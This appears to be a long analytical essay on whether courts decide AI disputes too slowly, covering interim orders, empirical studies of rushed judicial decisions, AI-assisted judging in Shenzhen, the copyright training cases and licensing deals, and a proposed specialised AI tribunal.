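A court can order a company to change or withdraw a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers. But if the company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, people can keep running copies they have already downloaded, even if a court orders the company to withdraw the model. An injunction would have to come before publication to have much effect.

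### Do interim orders make law?

An American trial judge's interim order, like a final ruling, does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court held in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that the order's conclusions do not even bind the same court at trial, because the parties have had little time to gather evidence when it is issued.

The losing side can appeal an interim order before the case ends, and the appeal can make binding law. The Ninth Circuit's *Napster* ruling came 14 months after the suit began, five times as fast as *Ross*, and courts still cite it on fair use and on liability for users' copying. However, an appeals court reviewing an injunction often decides only that one side will probably win, so a later litigant can argue that the full facts point the other way.

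German courts can issue a reasoned ruling on a central AI question within weeks in urgent cases. In May 2025 a consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts, which Meta planned to start doing on May 27. The court refused on May 23. After a summary examination, it concluded that Meta could probably rely on its legitimate interests under the GDPR and did not need users' consent. The ruling does not bind other courts, and urgent cases cannot be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. But it gave other developers a public indication of how senior German judges saw the question, which the Garante's fine against OpenAI did not.

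Much of India's law on deepfakes comes from interim orders. The Bombay High Court relied on the Anil Kapoor order in Arijit Singh's case, and later orders cite both. The cases seldom reach a full trial, so the provisional reasoning becomes the only reasoning available. Repeated citation makes it look settled, although in many of these cases no defendant has contested it.

The US Supreme Court has told lower courts to follow its interim orders in similar cases. It decides urgent requests on its emergency docket, usually without oral argument and sometimes without giving reasons. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, it let the president keep two members of federal labour boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. A trial judge then reinstated three members of a consumer safety agency. In July, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold because *Wilcox* covered the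 same situation. It said that its interim orders do not settle the merits, but that "they inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases".

In August 2025, in a dispute over cancelled research grants, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that lower court judges are "never free to defy" the Supreme Court's decisions, including its interim orders. The trial judge, William Young, apologised from the bench and said he had not realised that such orders were precedent.

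Consistency is a good reason for the Supreme Court's position. If the justices have suspended one injunction, a trial judge who grants an identical one a month later only invites another emergency appeal. But Justice Elena Kagan objected in *Boyle* that the majority's only basis was an earlier order that was itself barely explained. Judges need to know why the court ruled as it did to decide whether a new case is "like" the old one. That would be especially hard with AI. If the justices let a state enforce a chatbot law in a two-paragraph order without giving reasons, trial judges could not tell whether the ruling rested on free speech, the claimant's delay or a lack of irreparable harm.

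Both 2025 statements came in suits against the federal government, which brings most of the emergency requests behind this argument. It is less clear how much weight an interim order would carry in a private dispute between an author and an AI developer, and the Supreme Court has not issued one in such a case. The Court has also limited whom interim orders protect, holding in *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025) that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions broader than the claimants need. An urgent federal court order against an AI service would therefore protect the deepfake victim who won it, but other victims would have to file their own cases.

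## Do faster decisions contain more errors?

Judges sometimes rule on an urgent request within days and then decide the same case after full argument, so researchers can compare the quick ruling with the slow one. People fighting deportation from the United States can ask an appeals court for a stay, an order that lets them remain in the country until the court decides their appeal. In *Justice on the Fly*, Marouf, Kagan and Gill (2014) found that the courts had refused a stay in about half of the appeals that they later granted. Not every refusal was a mistake, because judges also weigh hardship and the public interest. But the refusals left people who would later win their appeals open to deportation, so the quick rulings were a poor guide to who needed protection.

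Few courts decide the same case twice, so researchers can rarely compare a fast decision with a slow one in the same case. Most instead look for an event that gave some decision-makers less time than others, for reasons unrelated to the cases, and compare the results.

### A four-month deadline in Dakar

In 2013 a government decree in Senegal gave judges in the civil and commercial chambers of Dakar's main trial court four months to finish the pre-trial stage, a series of public hearings where the two sides submit evidence and arguments. The stage had been taking 157 days and 8.3 hearings on average, and only about half of cases had met that limit. The decree also let a judge reject a claim at the first hearing if the evidence for it was too weak.

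The court introduced the decree in its six chambers on different dates between November 2013 and March 2014. Kondylis and Stein (2021), in *The Speed of Justice*, used these different dates to rule out other explanations. The pre-trial stage became shorter in each chamber around that chamber's own starting date, as it should have if the deadline mattered. Using 5,297 cases, they estimated that the decree cut the stage by 46 days, or by 43 if they assumed the same underlying trend in every chamber. An earlier version, Kondylis and Stein (2018), also estimated a 43-day cut. It notes that judges faced no penalty for missing the deadline and that the court had no system for tracking whether they met it. Even so, the share of cases that met it rose by 24 percentage points. Judges held fewer hearings and more often told the parties that an adjournment would be their last.

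The researchers could not determine which judgments were correct, so they looked for signs of haste. They counted how often the deciding judges sent a case back because of gaps in the pre-trial stage, and how often they postponed a decision. They also measured the length of the written reasons, the number of legal articles cited, and how often a party declared an intention to appeal. None of these measures changed noticeably.

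This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since a wrong judgment can be as long and cite as many sources as a right one. Most of the measures also cover only cases that reached the deciding judges. The share of claims rejected at the first hearing rose by 17 percentage points, and some of those claimants may have had a good case but needed another month to find the contract.

Under the reform, judges also spent about as long deliberating as before. Most of the time saved came from holding fewer hearings, which each chamber scheduled only twice a month. The study is therefore good evidence that a court can remove waiting time safely, but it didn't test the effect of giving judges less time to think.

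Delay also cost companies money. Their monthly revenue fell by about 8% when a case began, and by roughly 3% to 5% for every 100 days the case spent in the pre-trial stage. Firms told the researchers that managing a case took staff away from their normal work.

### The Six-Month List

American federal judges hold their posts for life and Congress cannot cut their pay, so in 1990 Congress tried to speed them up through public embarrassment. Every March and September, the federal courts publish what one judge called a "report of shame", which lists how many motions each judge has left undecided for more than six months, along with cases more than three years old.

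Under the list, a judge has about seven months, until March 31, to decide a motion filed on August 29, but thirteen months, until September 30, to decide one filed two days later. The two motions are otherwise much alike, so a difference in how judges handle them probably comes from the deadline.

*The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability* (de Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman, 2020) examines federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017 and a hand-coded sample of summary judgment motions. The list reduced the average time a motion was pending by 10 to 30 days, but judges took longer over some motions with distant deadlines. Judges also decided far more motions and closed far more cases in the week before each list. The paper reports "suggestive evidence" that they were making more errors.

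Law professor Suja Thomas reported some of that evidence on the legal site Jotwell, in a review of a 2018 draft. Appeals courts were 40% more likely to send back a case closed in a list week than one closed at another time. Motions decided near the deadline were 18% more likely to go the defendant's way. But judges may leave their hardest motions until last, and appeals courts might have overturned more of those decisions however long the judge had taken. Judges who missed one deadline had little reason to hurry before the next, and they left about a fifth of these overdue motions until three weeks before the following list.

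A newer study, Petkun's *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* (2026), handles the problem of hard motions better by comparing motions filed just before and just after the cut-off dates, regardless of when the judge decided them. The motions with the least time before they could appear on a list finished about 14% sooner than those with the most, and appeals courts overturned more of these faster decisions. Delays later in the case offset part of the time saved, and Petkun estimated the total saving across all motions at only about 4%.

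The appendix to a 2025 draft, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance*, shows how large the loss of accuracy might be. When judges had six more months before a motion could appear on the list, appeals courts upheld their decisions about three to four percentage points more often. The losing side was equally likely to appeal with or without the extra time. The result is weaker under some of Petkun's statistical checks, and the two groups of motions differed slightly, with prisoners' cases about two percentage points rarer in the group with more time. I still expect some real effect, because two research teams found the same pattern with different methods. But the effect is modest, and most judges would have met the deadline anyway, as the average motion took 5.4 months.

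*Nudges for Judges* (2021), an earlier version of Petkun's work, offers a simple model of why this happens. A judge divides effort between speed, which the public can see, and fairness, which it mostly cannot. If effort on one leaves less for the other, rewarding speed draws effort away from fairness. The same logic applies to any AI tribunal that advertises its average decision time.

### Patent examiners with half the time

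Patent examiners apply legal tests under time limits that researchers can measure to the hour, though they do not settle disputes between two parties. Examiners at the US patent office spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The office allots time by technology and pay grade, and each promotion cuts it by 10% to 15%. For an application in artificial intelligence, a junior examiner gets about 45 hours and a senior examiner gets about 23.

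Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through their promotions. As the time allotted to each application fell by about half, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications as obvious, a judgment that takes time. The share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points.

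Frakes and Wasserman count the extra patents that examiners grant when they have less time as mistakes. This assumes that examiners with enough time usually reach the right answer. The assumption has some support, because owners renewed the extra patents less often and later patents cited them less. Some of the promotions that cut examiners' time also reduced supervision, which could raise the grant rate by itself, but others cut the time without changing supervision.

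*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) strengthens the case that faster decisions contain more errors. It separated patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as how a patient takes it. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly easily, and promotions, which cut the time they have for each application, had no measurable effect on the validity of ingredient patents. Secondary patents need more judgment, and their likely validity fell by 10 percentage points after a promotion before recovering within a year. It rose when the patent office gave every examiner two extra hours per application in 2010. Less time therefore did more harm where the question was harder, which matters for courts facing new questions about AI.

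The law also determined which way the examiners' errors went. An examiner who cannot explain why an application fails must grant it, so a shortage of time favours the applicant. In court, the claimant usually has to prove the case, so a shortage of time probably favours the defendant. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, studied two Israeli court districts where judges' civil caseload fell for reasons unrelated to their performance. The judges put more work into each case, and plaintiffs won more often and recovered more of what they claimed. This does not prove that the extra victories were deserved, but it suggests that rushed judges would more often rule against people who say a chatbot harmed them.

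### Asylum appeals in about a week

Britain's Detained Fast Track put similar time pressure on people seeking asylum. From the early 2000s, the Home Office detained some applicants whose claims it thought it could decide quickly. Under rules made in 2014, an applicant who lost had two working days to appeal. The Home Office then had two working days to respond, the tribunal was supposed to hear the appeal within the next three, and the judge had another two to decide.

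The charity Detention Action challenged the rules, and the High Court held them unlawful in June 2015. The government suspended the system in early July, and the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling later that month. The appeal judges accepted that speed was a legitimate aim, but objected that in a significant number of cases detained people and their lawyers could not gather the evidence they needed in time. A judge could move a case out of the fast track, but the court did not consider this a sufficient safeguard, partly because lawyers had to show quickly why they needed more time.

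The ruling is evidence that the procedure was unfair, but it does not give an error rate because the courts did not count wrong decisions. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that decisions made under an earlier version of the rules were not automatically invalid. Each person had to show that the procedure had been unfair in their own case, which is hard to do years later.

The time limits were also unequal in practice. The Home Office already had its file when the time limit began, while the applicant might still need a medical report or a document from abroad. A person suing an AI company would be in a similar position to the applicant, because the company holds the logs.

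### Why reversal rates mislead

Reversal rates are the most common measure of error because courts already record them, but they can mislead. Suppose a slow court decides 1,000 large commercial cases and gets 100 of them wrong. The losers in 60 of those cases appeal and win, and another 60 losers appeal and fail, so the reversal rate is 50%. A fast court decides 1,000 small claims and gets 200 wrong, but only 10 of those losers can afford to appeal, and they win. Another 30 losers appeal and fail, so the reversal rate is 25%. By this measure the fast court looks twice as accurate, even though it made twice as many mistakes.

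People without a lawyer or money are the most likely to drop out of the process. The Ninth Circuit held that children facing deportation could use the ordinary appeals process to argue for a government-paid lawyer. Hausman (2024) objects that the court ignored thousands of children whom immigration judges had ordered deported and who could not appeal without a lawyer.

Reversal rates also depend on how much appeals judges defer to the decision-maker below, as the patent board's figures showed. They can change because the appeals judges are busy, even if the lower court has not changed.

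Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, tested this last possibility using a surge of immigration cases in the federal appeals courts. In 2002 the US Justice Department set out to clear a backlog of about 56,000 immigration appeals, and its appeals board began letting single members decide cases, often without giving reasons. The board doubled its output, and many more people took their cases to the federal appeals courts, mainly the Second and Ninth Circuits. Appeals from agency decisions in the Second Circuit rose from 237 in 2001 to 2,784 in 2005.

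Huang left out the immigration cases and looked only at ordinary civil appeals, which should have been unaffected unless the judges had less time for them. The two flooded courts began overturning district judges less often, while the rate in the other regional courts stayed about the same. The Second Circuit had also been overturning fewer decisions in 1998, when five of its thirteen seats were vacant, and the number recovered after the Senate filled four of them. A government agency's faster decisions had apparently made unrelated civil appeals harder to win.

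Other researchers are less sure. In 2016 the legal scholar Shay Lavie analyzed the same appeals data with different statistical methods and reached a different conclusion, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*. He found a fall of 1.3 percentage points in the Second Circuit but praised the Ninth for adapting its procedures.

Jon Newman, a judge on the Second Circuit, denied that this showed worse decisions. In *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation* (Newman, 2017), he pointed out that filings had risen by 66%, but cases that reached a panel of judges had risen by only 16%. He also disputed the assumption that busy judges uphold decisions to save time, because a judge can overturn a ruling by dealing with one winning argument but has to answer all the main arguments to uphold it. Lavie had not named any decision that the court should have overturned.

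Newman was defending his own court, but the last objection is strong, because nobody in this debate has an independent way to tell which decisions were correct. Perhaps the appeals judges were overturning too many decisions before the surge in cases. The finding still matters for reversal rates, because whether a lower-court ruling is overturned could depend on how busy the appeals court is that year.

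Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, reproduced Huang's result with Huang's data but could not find it in a different database of court opinions. In 24 state appeals courts between 1970 and 2024, each extra judge was associated with a rise of half a percentage point in the reversal rate, but the true effect could have been anything from a small fall to a rise of 1.3 points. Howell blames poor data rather than the theory, so Huang's finding remains plausible but unsettled.

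### What the Chinese 98% can show

The same problems affect the figure that about 98% of parties accepted the first judgment of China's internet courts. If roughly 2% of the 88,401 cases closed by October 2019 went to appeal, higher courts reviewed fewer than 1,800 of them. Even if all the appealed judgments had been wrong, the published figures would still look excellent. The figures cap the number of mistakes that higher courts could have corrected, but they don't show how many the internet courts made.

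Most of the cases were probably easy, and a short online hearing may be enough for an unpaid loan or a faulty purchase. The AI rulings are different because they involved small sums but raised important legal questions. An appeal made little financial sense in the Beijing case on AI images or the Hangzhou case on the chatbot's promise, although the answer mattered to millions of other users and companies.

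A better test would take a random sample of finished cases and ask experienced judges to decide them again without seeing the original result. How often the judges disagreed with one another would show how much disagreement is normal. The test would be expensive, but it would include people who never appeal.

### Does AI assistance change the trade-off?

If software does the clerical work, judges might decide more cases without thinking less about each one. Shenzhen is the largest experiment so far. Each judge in the city handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before (Zheng 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). The city's intermediate court built its own system on large language models in 2024. The system now covers 85 procedures, from filing and review to hearings and drafting, and courts in dozens more Chinese cities will adopt it.

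Shenzhen's judges averaged 744 cases each, or about three per working day, compared with two the year before. Judges elsewhere in the province averaged far fewer, so something changed in Shenzhen. But the city may also have received more simple cases or settled more of them early, and the count does not separate these effects from the software's.

The number of cases decided also doesn't measure accuracy. If the system saves a judge an hour of typing and searching, the judge can spend that hour on the next case without giving the last one less thought. If the judge instead relies on the system's summary and signs its draft, the judge decides more cases by deliberating less on each. If courts adopted the system on staggered dates during the planned expansion, researchers could investigate which is happening by repeating the Dakar study and adding a blind review of a sample of judgments.

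In March 2026, Zhang Jun, the president of China's top court, told the national legislature that AI must remain an assistant and that only judges can bear responsibility for a judgment, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). But a judge with three cases a day may find it hard to check everything they are responsible for.

In July 2025 two American judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained invented quotations or other false statements. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI tools, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Lawyers in the cases noticed the mistakes, but such mistakes might go unnoticed when one side has no lawyer.

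In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied which side the precedent favoured and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The model followed precedent and mostly ignored sympathy, while the judges had done nearly the reverse. Whether that makes the model more accurate depends on whether good judging means applying precedent strictly. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and the experiment is not much help with questions that have little precedent, such as whether a chatbot is a product.

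In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in which both sides agree to a decision based only on documents. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing the final version. These disputes are a sensible place to start because they resemble one another and the parties have chosen the process. But errors are hard to measure here, because courts have so little power to review awards that a low rate of successful challenges would be almost no evidence that the awards are correct.

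### Waiting, evidence and deliberation

A court that wants to decide AI cases sooner can cut the time a case spends waiting, the time the parties get to gather evidence, or the time the judge spends thinking. The evidence suggests that waiting time is the safest to cut. For example, an earlier hearing date in the *Ross* appeal would have saved time without shortening the judges' deliberation, although it would have delayed another case unless the court had spare capacity.

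Shorter deadlines for evidence are riskier, mainly for the side that does not already hold the records. A tribunal could reduce this risk by making the AI company hand over the relevant logs before the claimant's deadline begins to run. It could also allow extensions for good reason, as Congress did for the patent board.

Cutting deliberation saves the least time. If American appeals judges wrote every opinion overnight, a typical case would still take about two and a half years from the first filing. Deliberation also matters most on new questions. A strict deadline in *Ross* would have sent the case to a jury on reasoning the trial judge no longer believed.

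## Do slow courts give AI developers permission in practice?

Time spent gathering evidence and deliberating can make a ruling more accurate, but the disputed practice usually continues in the meantime. Critics say slow courts therefore give developers de facto permission, meaning that developers can continue because no court has ruled, even though no law allows the practice. Wilf-Townsend, who made the fullest case for this view in May 2026, argues that delay also changes the eventual ruling.

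### From delay to reliance

Whether developers may train on copyrighted work was an obvious legal question as soon as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to Wilf-Townsend, when no court answers such a question, developers carry on and their products spread through businesses. Investors and customers commit money on the assumption that the practice is lawful, which creates what lawyers call a reliance interest. By the time a judge rules, forbidding the practice would do great economic damage. Most open questions about AI allow a plausible ruling either way, so the judge will tend to choose the one that avoids that damage.

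He compares two records from the first three months of 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. The docket in *New York Times v. OpenAI* gained 184 entries, reaching 1,266, while the lawyers argued about evidence. By late October the docket for the combined OpenAI cases had passed 2,200 entries, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), and the judge still had not ruled on fair use.

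The comparison shows how different the two speeds are, but not how much of the revenue depends on the disputed question. Anthropic is not a party to the *Times* case, and many of its customers use Claude to write software. If the publishers won, Anthropic might have to license news articles or train without them, and nobody knows how much worse a model trained without them would be at coding.

On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department put the economic stakes directly before the judge by filing a *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the OpenAI cases. The department argues that training on copyrighted text is fair use, and that a contrary ruling would hamper innovation, threaten national security and help competitors in countries that do not consistently respect American copyright. It adds that publications, including the *Times*, already use language models in their work.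 Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reports that this appears to be the government's first intervention in the AI training cases, and that the brief is only advisory. Still, a 2024 ruling by Judge Stein would have come before this administration took office, when there was far less evidence of how widely people use the models.

### Six years in computing

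American judges worried about the same problem in 2001. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*, the D.C. Circuit reviewed a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by undermining the rival web browser Netscape. The seven judges remarked that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

The six years in that line ran from Microsoft's first disputed conduct, though people often quote it as a complaint about slow courts. The lawsuit itself took three years from complaint to appeals ruling, which the judges considered quick for such a large case. The trial judge put it on a fast track, limited each side to 12 main witnesses and started the trial five months after the government sued.

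The D.C. Circuit worried that by the time a court finds a company liable, the market may have changed so much that an order against the old conduct achieves little, even though the conduct did harm. The judges still upheld part of the monopoly finding against Microsoft, and wrote that a late ruling shows law-abiding firms where the limits are, while the threat of private damages deters others. But they threw out the order to split the company in two, partly because the trial judge had issued it without hearing evidence on remedies. He had hurried at the stage where the passage of time made new evidence most necessary. The Justice Department stopped seeking the break-up that September.

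The government's case against Google's search monopoly went similarly. In September 2025, almost five years after the suit began, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. In both cases the company lost on liability, and the passage of time mainly affected what the court could sensibly order.

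Microsoft also could not ignore the lawsuit while it lasted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the case had already punished the company through legal costs, bad publicity, distracted executives and a fall in market value of hundreds of billions of dollars. The fall in market value is a doubtful measure of the case's effect, since technology shares in general crashed during the same period.

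### Why delay did not protect Ross

Ross Intelligence had far less money than Microsoft. On December 11, 2020, seven months after Thomson Reuters sued, it announced that it was closing, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. LawSites' *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020) reproduces the company's statement. Insurance was covering Ross's legal costs, but the suit had made it impossible to raise another round of investment, and the company, which had raised about $13 million since 2015, was running out of cash. Its search engine was to go offline on January 31, 2021, more than two and a half years before the first summary judgment opinion.

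Investors stayed away from Ross even though Thomson Reuters's claim looked uncertain. At a hearing in November 2020, the judge then handling the case asked Thomson Reuters's lawyer whether the company was "just completely speculating" that Ross had used its material.

A faster court might not have saved Ross, because the judges who eventually decided the main questions ruled against it. But an early loss would have left the founders some money to rebuild their training data without the headnotes.

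The outcome is also consistent with the reliance argument. The Third Circuit's decision, the only binding American ruling against AI training, was against Ross, which had stopped operating nearly six years earlier and had no customers or investors left to harm. Ross had presented the case as one about the future of AI legal technology, but Montgomery-Reeves declined to treat it that way.

Delay usually helps a party that can keep doing what it wants while a case is pending and has the money to last. OpenAI meets both conditions. Ross could legally carry on but could not raise money, and Anthropic could not keep its government customers during its dispute with the Pentagon without an urgent order. Wilf-Townsend therefore seems too pessimistic in writing that "there is no real way to tell, in advance, who benefits" from slow courts.

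### The price of legal risk

Legal uncertainty still costs rich developers money. A judge approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz* on July 20, 2026, after authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books it covered, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that the first payments were due by November 15, about 27 months after the authors sued.

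The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 equaled between two and five months of its revenue at the time. By the spring of 2026, it equaled less than one month's. The most practical benefit of delay to a fast-growing developer may be that the bill for old conduct stays roughly the same while the company's ability to pay it multiplies.

AI developers could owe more in other cases. In November 2025, nine regional newspaper publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft for more than $10 billion, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2025). In the combined news cases, minimum statutory damages of $750 for each of the 10.8 million works involved would total about $8 billion, although a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work, which would reduce the total.

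Developers have also been buying licences while the courts deliberate, and *AI Litigation v Licensing* (2025) contrasts the slow lawsuits with the fast deals. Rob Kelly, who tracks public agreements in Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), counted none in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 28 in 2024. His total reached 91 by June 2026, of which OpenAI had signed 24, while Anthropic had announced none. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) put the total at 99 by late September.

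The best-known deal is News Corp's with OpenAI, worth $250 million over five years. The academic publisher Wiley earned $44 million from two agreements, and the picture agency Shutterstock expected $138 million from AI licensing in 2024 (Quartz, 2026). Some deals end lawsuits. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha dropped its case against OpenAI in return for a commercial agreement.

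Kelly thinks OpenAI buys licences partly to avoid lawsuits and partly to win publishers' goodwill. In 2024 the vast majority of deals included training, but by Kelly's count training is now the emphasis in only 40 to 50 percent, and more of the money pays for chatbots to fetch current articles. A developer would have to pay for this morning's paywalled news even if training on old articles were clearly lawful, as the Justice Department's brief also points out. The growth in deals therefore overstates how much developers fear the copyright cases.

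Publishers without a famous name get little from this market. In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (2026), Pachal writes that the buyers set the terms, and that brokers have built an estimated $1 billion business reselling scraped content while little of the money reaches newsrooms. Three weeks later, in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (2026), he thought the big agreements were slowing down. They have not stopped, though. Davies (2026) reports in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Meta has signed a multi-year deal with the magazine publisher.

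### When delay holds AI back

An open legal question can also discourage people from using AI. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a company in health care that cannot tell who will be liable if an AI tool contributes to a wrong diagnosis. The company may sensibly decide to avoid the tool until the rules are clearer.

This probably applies to some uses of medical AI much more than others. In an American Medical Association survey, 66% of American doctors said they used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, so uncertainty did not stop adoption in general. But many of those uses were administrative, such as drafting notes, where a doctor can correct a mistake before it hurts anyone. A hospital has more reason to hold back a system that decides which patients a doctor sees first.

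Quick rulings do not necessarily restrain developers. The Hangzhou chatbot ruling and the Cologne decision on Meta's training both came quickly and favoured the developer. If those rulings are wrong, they gave the developers permission sooner and with more authority than the absence of a ruling would have.

### The case for waiting

The US Supreme Court has argued for caution in ruling on new technology. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a police officer claimed that his employer violated his privacy by reading text messages on his work pager. The justices ruled against him on narrow grounds and declined to settle how much privacy employees have in such messages. The Court warned that the judiciary "risks error by elaborating too fully" on emerging technology before its role in society is clear. Four years later, when most Americans owned a smartphone, the Court held unanimously in *Riley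 v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone.

The Supreme Court's wait to rule on phone searches probably produced a better rule, because by 2014 the justices could see that a phone holds far more information than a wallet. But in the meantime some state courts allowed police to search phones without a warrant, and the delay harmed the people they searched.

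The *Times* case offers a more recent argument for waiting. After the long fight over ChatGPT's logs, OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors. The figure comes from one side and covers only exact copying, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbot summarises an article closely enough to replace it. Even so, a judge ruling in 2024 would have had to guess how common copying was. That evidence matters less to whether the initial training was lawful, a question Alsup decided in ten months.

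Congress is unlikely to settle the fair-use question before the courts do. The White House opposed legislation that would interfere with the courts' resolution of it, according to the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts*. That position is reasonable if the courts decide soon, but it makes each further year of litigation more harmful.

The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, doubts that lawsuits are a good way to govern AI at any speed. *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues that they give late, piecemeal signals, often about technology that has already changed. In its view, the uncertainty mainly hurts small developers, who withdraw products or settle weak claims because they cannot afford years in court. The institute prefers industry standards enforced by courts, disclosure rules that tighten as risks grow, supervised trials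 of new products and quick remedies for common disputes.

Ross's closure supports R Street's point about small companies. R Street is less convincing when it says that litigation hides useful facts behind confidentiality agreements. That is true of the *Garcia* settlement, but the *Benavides* family obtained crash data that Tesla said it could not find. An industry standard would not have forced anyone to look for that data.

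### Copyright, injury and discrimination

The claim that slow courts give AI developers permission in practice is strongest in copyright, because developers have trained on copyrighted work for years while the central question stayed open. It is harder to show that relying on this delay makes judges rule for developers. The Betamax case gives some support for this. Film studios sued Sony over its video recorder in 1976, and an appeals court ruled for them in 1981. The Supreme Court reversed by a single vote in 1984, when millions of households already owned a recorder. The majority remarked that Congress had never told millions of viewers that recording a programme at home was illegal.

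Wilf-Townsend sees the same reluctance in *Bartz*, because Alsup penalised the piracy and not the training. But Alsup may simply have thought that training was lawful. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology, and wrote that companies would find a way to pay if they needed the books as much as they claimed. Judges can also find infringement and order payment instead of an injunction, so they do not have to choose between approving a practice and wrecking an industry.

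Developers made their clearest changes in conduct before any court had ruled on fair use in their disputes. Anthropic began buying and scanning print books in 2024, partly for legal reasons, months before authors sued it. Record companies settled with the AI music generators Udio and Suno in late 2025, and Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes plans for subscription services that train only on licensed music. Copyright risk has changed how some developers obtain their training material, but there is little sign that a ruling has made any large developer stop training.

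Reliance should matter less in injury cases, because a court can require a safer design without forbidding chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Within about a week the company announced parental controls. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November, six months after Conway's ruling in *Garcia*. Regulators and legislators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

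Juries have also ruled against a large, established industry. Wilf-Townsend notes that juries in California and New Mexico returned major verdicts against Meta and Google over harm from their social media products, which had been on the market for well over a decade. The main problems with delay in injury cases are that more people may get hurt before a company changes its design and that injured people wait a long time for compensation.

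In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, alleging that it had repeatedly rejected him because of his age, race and disability. Employers kept using the software while the court took 17 months to decide that he could sue Workday as the employers' agent, and another ten to let him notify other applicants over 40.

A settlement has changed conduct in at least one case. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, was sued in 2022 and agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million. It also agreed to stop scoring applicants with housing vouchers for five years unless outside experts validated its method.

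Most people with a similar complaint never reach a judge. R Street lists obstacles including arbitration clauses, strict limits on group claims and the difficulty of proving a concrete injury from a biased automated decision. Many applicants also do not know that software rejected them or how it treated everyone else, and faster courts would not help those who never learn they have a claim. Federal agencies could investigate on applicants' behalf, but in April 2025 President Trump told them to give low priority to cases based on a practice's unequal effects. Those effects are often the only kind of evidence an applicant has against an algorithm.

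## Would a specialised AI tribunal do better?

In September 2025 Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, suggested that the United States might need a tribunal built for AI disputes. *Law at the speed of innovation* (Dominguez Braswell, 2025) argues that backlogs delay the cases that could settle the law, and that generalist judges cannot study every new technology in depth. Adjudicators who know how AI systems work and fail could rule sooner. They would also rule on concrete facts, so their decisions could be narrower than a statute.

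She presents this as an idea to consider, not a finished plan, and sketches three forms it could take. Congress could create a commission that hears a regulator's cases, a tribunal that both sides agree to use, or a body that answers technical questions for ordinary courts.

### The workplace safety commission

Dominguez Braswell's main model is the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which Congress created in 1970. If an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cites a warehouse for an unguarded machine, the employer has 15 working days to contest the citation. An administrative law judge at OSHRC, which is independent of OSHA, then hears the case. The judge's decision becomes final unless one of the three commissioners picks it for review within 30 days, and the losing side can appeal to a federal appeals court. In 1977 the Supreme Court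 allowed OSHRC to impose penalties without a jury, and *Jarkesy* left that decision standing.

The judges meet most of their deadlines. In the year to September 30, 2025, they closed every case in the simplified procedure for small penalties within a year, 96% of ordinary cases within 17 months and 91% of complex ones within 20 months, according to OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026). The agency treats a new legal question as a sign of complexity, so most AI questions would fall into the slowest group. These figures do not show that OSHRC is faster than a court, because they include settled cases, and only 23 of the 1,753 cases closed that year had a hearing. US district courts, counted the same way, close half of their civil cases in about seven months.

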